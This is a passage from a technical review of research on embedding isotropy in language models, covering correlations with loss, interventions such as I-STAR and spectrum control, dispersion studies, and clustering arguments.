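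The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the loss, the model's prediction error on text like its training data. A negative correlation means that models with higher scores tend to predict better. The last column gives the share of variation in the loss that the measure explains beyond what model size and amount of training explain, on models held out from the fit.

| Measure | No controls | Size and amount of text removed | All training settings controlled | Extra variation explained |
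|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding matrix, effective rank | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.003 |
| Unembedding matrix, average cosine | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0.001 |
| Unembedding matrix, partition score | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.029 |
| Last layer, effective rank | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.009 |
| Last layer, average cosine | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.001 |

In the unembedding matrix, models whose output vectors fill more dimensions and point in more varied directions have lower loss (first column), but most of this correlation disappears after controlling for training settings. Only the partition score keeps a statistically significant link to loss, and it explains at most about 3% of the variation.

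In the last layer, the correlation without controls has the opposite sign, with higher effective rank going with worse predictions. Model size probably explains this. The study reports effective rank as a share of the available dimensions, and the smallest models, which have the highest loss, have only 64 dimensions to fill. Controlling for size and the amount of text reduces the correlation from 0.77 to −0.01.

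One version of the analysis is evidence against this reading. When Kulkarni and colleagues subtracted the loss predicted by a scaling law, a standard formula based on model size and amount of training text, the remaining loss still had a correlation of 0.73 with last-layer effective rank. They take such results to mean that the measures contain information beyond size. But the scaling law may have fitted these small models badly, since a linear correction for the same two factors removed the correlation entirely.

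Their own version of IsoScore, rescaled so that 1 means isotropic, did no better. Its correlation with loss for the unembedding matrix was −0.28 without controls and 0.02 with them.

Training settings explain why the uncontrolled correlations are so strong. Larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix at every model size, while the loss first fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models predicted best with weak weight decay. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, instead of near zero, kept the rank higher and made the loss worse. More training text raised the rank and lowered the loss, so a high rank looks useful when models trained on different amounts of text are compared.

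Models with nearly the same loss can have very different geometry. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%.

Using one table for both input and output vectors, instead of two, made the unembedding matrix more isotropic by every measure at 4 million parameters, but the loss rose from 6.68 to 6.78. At 75 million parameters, sharing the table also raised the effective rank, the partition score and IsoScore, and the loss fell from 4.62 to 4.59.

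The study also tests an earlier hypothesis that low effective rank makes small models get worse late in training. Small Pythia models do get worse at that stage, and their effective rank drops sharply at the same time. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo version of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, identical except for how it arranges attention. It didn't get worse, and neither did a version trained with smaller batches, even though that version's effective rank fell much lower. Low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline.

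Geometry did matter for quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Several small models trained with weak weight decay had good loss despite an extremely low effective rank, then lost much of their performance after quantisation. With the other settings controlled, the correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.48 at 75 million parameters, the largest size, and close to 0 at 4 million. With only 18 models per size, this difference may be noise, but it leaves open whether rank matters more in models of ordinary size.

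The results for the unembedding matrix and the last layer aren't interchangeable. Last-layer representations varied much less than the unembedding matrix, and models with similar last-layer ranks had output vectors with very different average cosines. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't compute the partition score for the last layer because they consider it unreliable for a limited sample of hidden states. They also didn't examine the intermediate layers, where most of the disagreements between isotropy measures arise. Their work is good evidence against choosing a small model by the isotropy of its weights or last layer, but it provides little evidence about the middle layers of a large model.

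### Making embeddings more isotropic

Experiments that change isotropy avoid some of these problems. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding et al., 2022) tested three published methods for making transformers more isotropic.

- Cosine regularisation adds a penalty on the average cosine between output vectors.
- Spectrum control adds a penalty that stops a few singular values of the output matrix from dominating the rest.
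- Flow calibration trains a second, invertible network that maps the model's embeddings to a round normal distribution.

On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, they compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with and without these methods. Two of the 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce two or three such improvements. Spectrum control sometimes made a model give the same answer to every question.

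The translation results, from a multilingual model called M-BART, were more striking.

| Method | Partition score, English–Romanian | BLEU | Partition score, German–English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 26.2 | 0.89 | 22.8 |
| Cosine regularisation | 0.88 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 23.0 |
| Spectrum control (polynomial version) | 1.00 | 22.9 | 1.00 | 16.3 |

Spectrum control made the output vectors almost perfectly isotropic, as measured by the partition score, but made the translations much worse. In summarisation, it raised isotropy from 0.95 to 0.99, with a small drop in quality. Cosine regularisation changed neither isotropy nor quality. Flow calibration, tested on a smaller dataset, made no clear difference to translation quality but took about ten times as much computation per epoch.

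Ding and colleagues infer that isotropy and performance are negatively related, and advise against calibrating transformers for isotropy. The advice is sound, but the data don't fully support the inference. Only spectrum control changed isotropy much, and a penalty strong enough to stop a model from learning a task at all may do harm for reasons unrelated to isotropy. The scores in the table also describe the output matrix, not the token embeddings. The experiment does show that forcing the output vectors apart is a bad way to improve a trained model.

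### Making embeddings less isotropic

Rudman and Eickhoff, whose paper appeared in 2023 and at a 2024 conference, could push isotropy in either direction. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine benchmark tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering questions about a passage. Their method, I-STAR, changes the training loss to

loss = task loss + λ × (1 − IsoScore*)

where IsoScore* is the version of IsoScore that works on small samples. A positive λ makes the embeddings more isotropic and a negative λ makes them less so. They tried values of λ from −5 to 5, with five random seeds for each.

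The version with a negative λ beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. Many of the gains are within the noise. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT improved from 71.3% to 72.6%, but the standard deviations across seeds were 0.8 and 1.3 points. BERT's improvement on SQuAD, the question-answering task, is more convincing because its F1 score rose from 87.0 to 87.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

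I-STAR also had an advantage unrelated to isotropy, because Rudman and Eickhoff could choose among six values of λ and four of the shrinkage weight ζ in addition to the settings that every method shares. The best of these 24 combinations is likely to look slightly better than the baseline even if none of them helps.

The trend across λ is stronger evidence because it can't come from picking the best run. Performance tended to fall as the penalty raised IsoScore*, most clearly on SQuAD, RTE and STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. ALBERT showed no clear trend on two of the tasks. The STS-B result is surprising because isotropy usually helps on similarity tasks. But the model was fine-tuned on human ratings for this task, which is quite different from comparing embeddings by cosine without fine-tuning.

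Rudman and Eickhoff also compared I-STAR with cosine regularisation, this time applied to last-layer hidden states. Cosine regularisation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations. It mostly moved the mean of the embeddings, particularly along one coordinate, and left the last layers with IsoScore* values between 0.004 and 0.007. They therefore argue that earlier papers that used cosine to study isotropy were really studying the mean. However, the embeddings did become more isotropic in the directional sense, and this usually hurt performance too.

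The I-STAR results are harder to apply to single layers because the method pools the token embeddings of all layers before computing the score. A negative λ can therefore lower the score by moving the layers' means apart, even if each layer stays as isotropic as before. Rudman and Eickhoff also tried the penalty on individual layers, and report that the pooled version performed most consistently.

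They caution that fine-tuning forces a model to change quickly, and that pretraining with the same penalty might give different results. A pretrained model already has an anisotropic geometry that its later layers rely on. Disturbing that geometry could hurt performance even if a model trained to be isotropic from the start would do just as well.

Coskun and colleagues report a related result for larger decoders that answer multiple-choice questions. The isotropy cliff, a sharp drop in IsoScore, was steeper when the model was more accurate. The rank correlation between the change in isotropy and accuracy reached −0.92, and the change in isotropy predicted accuracy better than intrinsic dimension did. When they intervened to prevent the cliff, performance fell significantly.

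The intervention matters more than the correlation, which is the best result from several settings. But the intervention is still hard to interpret, because anything that prevents the cliff probably also disturbs the answer clusters that form there. The experiment supports the view that a well-performing layer can have low isotropy, but it doesn't isolate isotropy as the cause.

### Easy texts, hard texts and dispersion

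The best evidence that more spread-out embeddings are associated with better predictions comes from *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). They define dispersion as the average cosine distance between the final-layer vectors of different texts, which is 1 minus the average random cosine, computed on one vector per text. Trott and Rivière's mean cosine distance applies the same formula to tokens within a sentence, so it measures something different.

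They took 100,000 passages of 512 tokens, sorted them by perplexity and grouped passages of similar perplexity. Groups that the model predicted better had more widely dispersed vectors. This held for ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, on encyclopaedia articles, news and medical papers. In Llama 3.2 1B the correlation was absent in early layers and became stronger with depth. It appeared only after training.

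Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model pushes contexts with confident predictions into distinct regions of the space. This seems plausible, because to predict "Paris" with confidence, the last hidden state has to point towards the output vector for "Paris" and away from most others. Confident predictions of different words therefore need different directions, while an uncertain prediction can leave the vector near the average. If so, dispersion in the last layer largely measures how confident and varied the predictions are.

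They also tested whether dispersion could identify hard questions without knowing the answers. From each of several question sets, they built groups of 100 questions, varying the fraction that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the dispersion for the groups with the lowest and highest fractions on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and QuAIL, a reading test.

| Model | MMLU, all wrong | MMLU, all right | QuAIL, all wrong | QuAIL, all right |
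|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.092 | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.066 | 0.089 |

Every model's vectors are more dispersed for the questions it answers correctly than for those it gets wrong. Dispersion can rank questions for one model on one test, but a higher value doesn't identify the better model. On QuAIL, the 1B model's vectors for wrong answers are more than twice as dispersed as the 8B model's vectors for right answers.

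Li and colleagues compared dispersion with the model's perplexity on the question text, but that perplexity was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The probability the model assigns to its own answer would be a stronger baseline. If the explanation above is right, dispersion may be only an indirect measure of that probability.

They also predicted accuracy on MMLU from dispersion. They used 20% of the questions to learn the relation and 10% to choose among regression methods, then predicted accuracy on the other 70% with an average error of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. But the method needs labelled questions. Since MMLU has about 14,000 questions, measuring accuracy on the same 20% and assuming it applies to the rest would typically give an error of about one point.

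Li and colleagues used a different quantity, the dispersion gap, to choose between models. It uses the output vectors of words that matter for a task, such as digits for mathematics, and adds the average distance among those words to their average distance from ordinary words. They report that ranking a set of Qwen models by this gap gave the same order as ranking them by their scores on MATH, a mathematics test, with a correlation above 0.95.

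The distances in their appendix don't support this. The gap ranks the models correctly within each size, but the fine-tuned 1.5B model that scores 49.8% has a larger gap than the 14B model that scores 93.9%. Across the eight models in the appendix, the rank correlation between gap and score is about 0.43 with Euclidean distance and 0.14 with cosine distance. They recommend using the gap only within one family and size, which is good advice.

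The same gap correlated at 0.90 with mathematics scores and 0.95 with coding scores across 30 training checkpoints of one model, Olmo-7B. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because accuracy rises during training and would correlate with anything else that changes steadily over that time.

Li and colleagues' training experiments bear on cause and effect. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text with an extra loss term that rewards a larger average cosine distance between hidden states. They also ran the reverse experiment, with a term that pushes the hidden states closer together.

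| Learning rate | Perplexity after 1,000 steps, ordinary training | With spreading | With squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

Spreading the representations helped slightly, but squeezing them did much more harm. At the best learning rate, the gain from spreading was one point, much less than the gain from choosing the learning rate well. Perplexity halved between steps 500 and 1,000, so the models were still learning fast and the small gain might not last. The harm from squeezing shows that a model needs some room to separate its contexts, but not that more room than ordinary training provides will help.

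Training on a mixture of Wikipedia text and Python code, and rewarding only the distance between the two kinds of text, gave larger gains. At the middle learning rate, perplexity fell from 175.7 to 150.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.8 to 20.8 on code. But this method rewards separating two known groups, and a cloud of vectors that splits into two distant groups becomes less isotropic by IsoScore even as its average cosine similarity falls.

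That distinction partly reconciles the results of Li and colleagues with those of Rudman and Eickhoff. Li and colleagues changed the angles between hidden states during pretraining, while Rudman and Eickhoff changed how evenly the variance was spread during fine-tuning. A model could benefit from both lower cosines and less even variance, since both occur when contexts move apart into groups.

### Similarity, search and classification

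The evidence that higher isotropy helps is strongest for comparing texts by cosine similarity. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) cites five studies, including Mu and Viswanath's on static vectors, in which more isotropic embeddings agreed better with human ratings of sentence similarity. It also cites one that found gains in document search.

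Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, among others, argue that subtracting the mean is enough to restore isotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff object that this leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so isotropy is unlikely to explain the gains reported on similarity tasks. Their objection holds only for variance isotropy, because subtracting the mean does make embeddings more isotropic in direction. The gains are probably real, but may come more from making cosine a better measure of similarity than from improving the embeddings. Parupudi's comparison of 19 encoders fits this view, since alternatives to cosine helped almost only where a single coordinate held an unusually large share of the variance.

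Tsukagoshi and Sasano studied models that produce one embedding per text and take a written instruction saying what the embedding is for, such as retrieving relevant passages or classifying reviews. They embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and computed IsoScore for each instruction. The model gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with sentence similarity instructions. Across the four models that follow full instructions, scores differed roughly tenfold between the two kinds of task.

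The size of the change is easier to judge as a participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions in use, which can be calculated from IsoScore and the embedding dimension.

| Model | Dimensions | Classification | Clustering | Search queries | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 20 | 22 | 280 | 282 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 24 | 26 | 313 | 181 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | 33 | 58 | 458 | 219 |
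| mE5-large-inst | 1,024 | 21 | 42 | 180 | 144 |

The weights and texts are the same in every column, so the instruction alone causes the change. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that these models adapt to a trade-off between search, which needs fine distinctions between texts, and classification, which needs only the details that separate the classes.

One test of this used shortened embeddings. On classification, gte-Qwen2 lost very little with only 8 of its 3,584 dimensions. With 2 dimensions it scored 76.3, slightly more than the smaller model E5-large scored with all 1,024. Search and similarity scores fell steadily as the embeddings got shorter, though gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points on search with 512 dimensions. These results fit the isotropy scores well, but the experiment varies the length of the embedding, not its isotropy, so it doesn't show that making a classification embedding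 more isotropic would harm it, or that a search embedding works well because its isotropy score is high.

Comparing different models by IsoScore is less informative. E5-small scores about 0.44 with the prefix for search queries and E5-large scores 0.20, although the larger model has better embeddings. This is partly because IsoScore divides by the number of available dimensions. E5-small has 384 dimensions and E5-large has 1,024, so their participation ratios are about 170 and 208, which reverses the order. gte-Qwen2 has an IsoScore of 0.078 for similarity but uses more dimensions than either.

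Search quality also includes how well a model copes with altered inputs, as well as its accuracy on clean queries. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) correlates isotropy with this robustness, because an even spread of meaning might make embeddings more stable. It describes the link between isotropy and performance as "more nuanced than previously assumed". An isotropy score could predict stability without predicting accuracy, so finding no link with one doesn't rule out a link with the other.

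## Why can an anisotropic representation still be a good one?

A classifier has to separate only a few groups, which takes only a few directions. This is probably why the classification instructions in the previous section produced embeddings that used so few dimensions. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue mathematically that variance isotropy, as measured by IsoScore, conflicts with tight clusters, and therefore with training a linear classifier. The conflict exists when there are few classes and many dimensions, but it applies less broadly than they claim.

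### Tight clusters against even variance

They measure cluster quality with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points of its own class, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other class. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score approaches 1 when classes are tight and far apart, and it is negative for a point that is closer to another class than to its own.

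The argument has four steps.

1. Raising the silhouette means shortening the distances within classes and lengthening the distances between them.
2. IsoScore depends on the variance along each principal axis, which is half the mean squared distance between pairs of points along that axis.
3. Maximising isotropy therefore means maximising the distances between all pairs of points, whatever their class.
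4. Two points of the same class can't be both as close and as far apart as possible, so the two goals are compatible only if no two points share a class.

Linear classifiers enter through the dot product. A linear classifier scores a class by multiplying the embedding x by a vector c for that class, and

x·c = (|x|² + |c|² − |x − c|²) / 2

If vector lengths stay fixed, an embedding's score for its own class can rise only if it moves closer to that class's vector, and its scores for other classes can fall only if it moves away from theirs. In the limit, each class shrinks to a single point, which is also the best possible clustering. Mickus and colleagues concede that they don't formally prove this last step.

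They tested the prediction by training the embeddings themselves. Each embedding started as a word2vec vector or as the output of SBERT, a family of models that produce one vector per sentence. They trained these vectors together with a linear classifier for 1,000 steps and left the original models unchanged.

| Starting embeddings | Task | Correlation between silhouette and IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
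| SBERT | Positive or negative sentiment | −0.808 |
| SBERT | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.878 |
| word2vec | Part of speech | −0.947 |
| word2vec | Broad category of meaning | −0.978 |

The silhouette rose and IsoScore fell during training. The same happened on eight GLUE tasks with three SBERT models, where every correlation was below −0.838. The direction of the trend is good evidence, but the size of the correlations adds little because they are computed over successive steps of the same training run. Any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation.

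The sentiment task shows why IsoScore had to fall. With two classes, the gradient on every embedding points along the difference between the two class vectors, so plain gradient descent stretches the cloud of embeddings along one direction at a time and barely changes the other 383. The experiments used Adam, which rescales each coordinate, so this is only roughly true of them. They also don't test what happens when there are more classes than dimensions.

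### Two clusters, then four

Suppose one class has the points (s, 1) and (s, −1), and the other has (−s, 1) and (−s, −1). Increasing s moves the classes apart. The last row of the table instead uses four classes, centred on (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10). Each class has two points, 2 apart, and the line between them is at right angles to the line from the origin to the class centre.

| Arrangement | Silhouette | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
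|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, s = 1 (a square) | 0.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Two classes, s = 3 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| Two classes, s = 10 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Four classes | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rows match what Mickus and colleagues predict. The last row has tight clusters and perfectly even variance, which contradicts their conclusion that a point cloud can't both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters.

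The error is in the step from IsoScore to pairwise distances. The derivation starts from the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones, which equals √(PR/d), where PR is the participation ratio. It then drops the denominator of that cosine, and the paper lists this among its limitations. Only the total variance is left, which can be arbitrarily large even when all the points lie on a single line. The expression needs the denominator to measure how evenly the variance is spread. With the denominator restored, points of the same class don't need to be far apart, as long as the classes spread evenly over the space.

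If K classes in a d-dimensional space have each shrunk to a point, they span at most K − 1 dimensions, so IsoScore can't exceed (K − 2)/(d − 1). This limit is 0 for two classes and 0.013 for 12 classes in 768 dimensions. A good classifier with few classes will therefore look almost completely anisotropic by IsoScore.

This limit doesn't apply when there are more classes than dimensions. GPT-2 chooses the next word from about 50,000 tokens and has 768 dimensions, so its last layer could in principle form a tight cluster for every next word and still spread its variance evenly across dimensions. Very unequal word frequencies make this harder, because the clusters for common words would have to sit closer to the mean to avoid dominating the variance, but the argument doesn't rule it out. Low IsoScores in language models therefore need another explanation, such as the rogue dimensions and giant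 tokens described in earlier sections.

The argument also does not apply to directional isotropy. Adding the same vector to every point can raise the average cosine from 0 to 0.99, but it does not change the distances between points, so the silhouette and IsoScore stay the same. Two tight clusters of equal size on opposite sides of the origin have an average cosine near 0.

Mickus and colleagues also use their result to explain why findings on isotropy conflict. Benefits tend to appear in tasks that need graded rankings, such as sentence similarity and search, where clusters would cause sudden jumps in cosine. They list one exception, *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), in which Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned models on sentence similarity and found that enforcing isotropy made the results worse. Mickus and colleagues conjecture that those models had learned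 to assign sentences to clusters. That seems possible, but an explanation that accommodates exceptions this easily is hard to test.

### Is each cluster isotropic on its own?

A layer made up of separate clusters can be anisotropic as a whole even if each cluster is isotropic. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), by Cai, Huang, Bian and Church, makes a similar argument. It reports that the vectors of models such as BERT mostly lie in a narrow cone, but that the cone contains isolated clusters and the vectors are isotropic when viewed at this local level.

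Their local measure takes three steps.

1. Group the embeddings into clusters, for example with k-means.
2. Subtract each cluster's mean from its members.
3. Average the cosines between members of the same cluster, and between members of different clusters. Values near 0 count as isotropic.

In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) applied it to 2,168 invoices in 12 accounting categories. They embedded each invoice with a small SBERT model and with DeBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, whose token embeddings they averaged. From each embedding they subtracted the mean of its accounting category and, separately, the mean of its k-means cluster.

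| | SBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 384 | 768 |
| Principal axes that hold 80% of the variance | 61 | 7 |
| Average cosine, all pairs | 0.282 | 0.933 |
| Average cosine within a category | 0.478 | 0.938 |
| The same, after subtracting the category's mean | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Average cosine within a k-means cluster, after subtracting its mean | −0.015 | 0.002 |

The average cosine of centred vectors with similar lengths is always close to 0, whatever their arrangement (see the section on what each measure rewards), so it can't support Ceccherini and colleagues' description of the centred embeddings as almost perfectly isotropic. In DeBERTa, cosines within categories are barely higher than cosines overall, so the categories explain under a tenth of the spread. Most of the variance within categories therefore probably lies along the same seven axes, whereas in an isotropic cloud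 it would be spread evenly in all directions.

The abstract of *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* may support the same conclusion, since it reports low-dimensional manifolds (curved sheets or threads within the larger space) as well as clusters. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) describes that paper as the first to identify such manifolds in the embeddings of masked language models, such as BERT. A cluster on a nearly flat sheet can't have equal variance in all 768 dimensions, even though its offsets from its own mean average to zero.

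The choice of measure also explains the dispute over whether GPT-2 is locally isotropic. It was isotropic when Cai and colleagues measured it with cosines, but not when measured with the partition score. Rajaee and Pilehvar attribute the difference to cosine, and they seem to be right.

The clusters are well supported. Before centring, pairs of SBERT invoice embeddings in the same k-means cluster had an average cosine of 0.708, against 0.265 for pairs in different clusters. The clusters largely matched the vendors, although nobody had trained the model to recognise vendors. So the cone contains useful structure. "Locally centred" would describe the rest of the finding more accurately than "locally isotropic".

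### Grouping documents and word senses

If anisotropy harmed clustering, then making embeddings more isotropic should produce better clusters. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, checked this with BERT and RoBERTa on five collections of between 2,225 and 12,000 documents. They represented each document by the last layer or by the average of all layers, and compared the raw vectors with three versions reduced to 10 dimensions:

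- PCA, which keeps the 10 strongest principal axes
- whitened PCA, which also gives each of those axes equal variance
- UMAP, which builds a graph of nearest neighbours and lays it out in fewer dimensions

They clustered the results with ordinary k-means and with spherical k-means, which uses cosine similarity, and scored how well the clusters matched the documents' true topics.

| Version | Isotropy compared with raw vectors | Clustering |
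|---|---|---|
| PCA | Lower | About the same as raw |
| Whitened PCA | Much higher | Better than raw |
| UMAP | Lower in most cases | Better than whitened PCA |

Averaging all the layers also gave better clusters and lower isotropy than using the last layer alone. Across 80 combinations of model, layers, collection and version, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and none was significant. The study shows only that isotropy had little relation to clustering quality, although Mickus and colleagues cite it as showing that high anisotropy yields good clusters.

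The pooled correlations could mask a modest effect within each collection, because some collections are much easier to cluster than others. But the comparison between versions is persuasive by itself, since the most and the least isotropic versions both outperform the raw vectors. UMAP probably helps because it pulls neighbours together, not because it makes the representation anisotropic.

The weak link has a geometric reason. The isotropy scores in the study were 1 minus the average cosine and two versions of the partition score, all of which depend on the mean. Ordinary k-means uses distances, which a shared mean doesn't affect. Spherical k-means does use cosines, but in a narrow cone around a long mean m, the cosine distance between two embeddings is about D²/(2|m|²), where D is the distance between them perpendicular to m. A longer mean shrinks every cosine distance by the same factor,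 so the nearest cluster stays the same. We should therefore expect the cosine version to lose as little as it did, though this surprised Ait-Saada and Nadif.

Simons (2024) found a similar result for word meanings in *Meaning at the Planck Scale?*, which compared five BERT-type models on the word "Planck". The word can mean the physicist, his constant, a space mission or a research society, among other things. Simons averaged the embeddings of each sense into a prototype and assigned each occurrence to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. On 1,186 occurrences from Wikipedia, astroBERT, trained on astrophysics papers, kept its F1 score (combining precision and recall) above 0.97 however many senses it had to separate. Ordinary BERT dropped to about 0.93 on the harder versions of the task.

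Yet astroBERT had the most crowded embeddings of the five, with an average cosine near 0.5 between random pairs. The least crowded model, at just under 0.1, was BERT after further training on physics papers, and it also beat ordinary BERT. Training on the right subject mattered more than isotropy here. The five models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of geometry, but they show that embeddings in a fairly narrow cone can still encode fine distinctions that cosine similarity can detect.

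### Is concentration a form of compression?

Some researchers go further and suggest that anisotropy is useful. On this view, a model that concentrates its variance in a few directions has found a compact description of its input. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this concentration may act as a natural regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), which would help large models generalise.

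The supporting evidence involves several kinds of dimension that are easy to confuse. Fine-tuning studies reviewed in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* found that a model can adapt to a new task by changing its weights in only a few directions, but this result concerns weights, not embeddings. *Less is More* measured the intrinsic dimension of embeddings within small neighbourhoods during training and fine-tuning, and found that falls in its average tended to accompany and predict gains in performance. This is not evidence that a low IsoScore is good, because a cloud of points can have low local dimension and still have its variance spread evenly across directions, as points on a circle do.

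Bernas and colleagues instead ask why training would produce the concentration. They assume that the embeddings around a frequent token lie close to a smooth curved surface. An embedding's offset from the token's centre then has a tangent part v, which runs along the surface, and a normal part n, which the curvature adds at right angles to it. At a small distance t from the centre, the length of v is about t, but the length of n is proportional to t². On the parabola y = x²/2, for example, a step of 0.1 along the x-axis lifts the curve by only 0.005.

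The gradient that updates a layer's weights is the product of the error signal and the layer's input, so the tangent part of the update is proportional to t and the normal part to t². The normal part is smaller by a factor of about t, so the layer learns to respond mostly to the tangent directions. Later gradients then depend even more on those directions, which increases the imbalance. Attention strengthens the effect because its scores multiply two embeddings together, making the tangent contribution proportional to t² and the purely normal one to t⁴.

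The derivation is suggestive but doesn't prove its conclusion, because the estimates for the two parts are both upper bounds, and the ratio of two upper bounds doesn't determine the ratio of the quantities themselves. The tangent update could also be small, for instance if the error signal is unrelated to v. Because the derivation starts by subtracting the token's centre, it can explain uneven variance around that centre but not the shared shift that produces high average cosines. Bernas and colleagues limit the claim to small t and early training.

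They tested the idea on ten models with 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For selected tokens, they used the directions in which the embeddings varied most during the first 30% of training as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then compared the share of the gradient in those directions with the share in an equal number of directions at right angles to them. The table gives the results for EuroBERT-610m, a multilingual encoder.

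| Position in the model | Ratio, early in training | Ratio, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first layer | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Output of first layer | 68.6 | 256 |
| Middle layer | 21.3 | 2.3 |
| Last layer | 20.6 | 1.6 |

Removing the chosen directions from the middle layer's gradient raised the gradient's IsoScore* by 24% early in training and by 2% late in training, while removing the comparison directions barely changed it.

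The test's design made a high ratio almost certain, though. The measured gradient is a sum of embeddings, each multiplied by an error signal. Even with random error signals, most of that sum would lie in the directions where the embeddings vary most, which are the directions the test selects. The result confirms that stretched inputs produce stretched updates, which is one link in the feedback loop, but it doesn't show that training favours those directions for any other reason. Repeating the test with the error signals shuffled between tokens would show how much of the ratio remains.

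Their measurements during training are more direct evidence of contraction, though the contraction was uneven. The effective rank of the feed-forward activations fell from about 30 to 2 in the last layer of SmolLM2-360M, but stayed above 200 in the middle layer of Pythia-410M.

Whether such a contraction is useful depends on which directions remain, and IsoScore doesn't measure this. Bernas and colleagues point out that two layers with the same eigenvalues get the same score even if their variance lies in different directions. Two axes with nearly all the variance could separate right answers from wrong ones, or first tokens from the rest. Coskun and colleagues address this by reporting label structure alongside isotropy. They check whether each point's five nearest neighbours share its label, and whether k-means clusters match the correct answers or the model's own predictions. Without a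 check like this, a low score doesn't show that the compression is useful.

### Hard for the observer or hard for the model?

A classifier can pick up fine distinctions even when embeddings are crowded together, contrary to the objection that crowding makes such distinctions hard to read. Suppose a word has the embedding (100, 1) in one sense and (100, −1) in another. The cosine distance between them is 0.0002, which is easy to lose among the other differences between sentences, but a classifier that looks only at the second coordinate separates the senses perfectly.

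The example generalises. If we shift all the embeddings by the same vector, or multiply them by any invertible matrix, a linear classifier can adjust its weights and offset to undo the change, so it can still draw the same distinctions. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so these changes can alter it. Transformer layers read embeddings through learned matrices, which makes them much more like the classifier, so cosine similarity may be a poor guide to what the next layer can use.

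Rajaee and Pilehvar centred each cluster of embeddings and deleted its strongest principal axes. They then tested BERT on sentence similarity and on six classification tasks. For the classification tasks, they trained a small network on the embeddings.

| Test of BERT | Original embeddings | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (rank correlation × 100) | 47.4 | 66.0 |
| Classification, average of six tasks | 61.2 | 63.2 |

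GPT-2 gained even more on sentence similarity, from 24.8 to 62.3. The models weren't retrained, so the embeddings must already have contained the information about meaning. The trained network had found most of what it could use without the correction, as expected if crowding mainly interferes with our measurements. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and the correction was tuned on the similarity task, but the contrast is large. Timkey and van Schijndel reached the same view in their work on rogue dimensions, where standardising revealed quality that raw cosines had obscured.

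Some of the deleted directions encoded verb tense. In BERT, two uses of a verb with the same meaning but different tenses were on average further apart (14.87) than two uses with the same tense but different meanings (14.24). After the correction, the order reversed (10.32 against 10.50). Tense makes it harder to compare meanings, but a model needs it to produce grammatical sentences.

Crowding can still cause problems. A classifier can undo a stretched space in principle, but it has to learn how from limited data, and directions with little variance are slow to learn. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that training converged faster on the corrected embeddings. Ceccherini and colleagues also tried DeBERTa's classification token, a special token meant to represent the whole text. With full invoice text, one axis held 80% of the variance and mostly reflected the length of the vector. A linear classifier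 trained on these embeddings got almost nothing right in some of the smaller categories. SBERT, whose embeddings were far less crowded, did much better, though it had also been trained to compare sentences. The quantisation results in the previous section suggest that low-precision storage can also permanently erase small differences.

Trott and Rivière's test of ambiguous words belongs with the observer's view, because it compares embeddings by cosine distance. Training a linear classifier on the same embeddings to distinguish "lamb" the meat from "lamb" the animal would help show whether the multilingual models have lost the distinction or only made it harder to detect with cosine distance.
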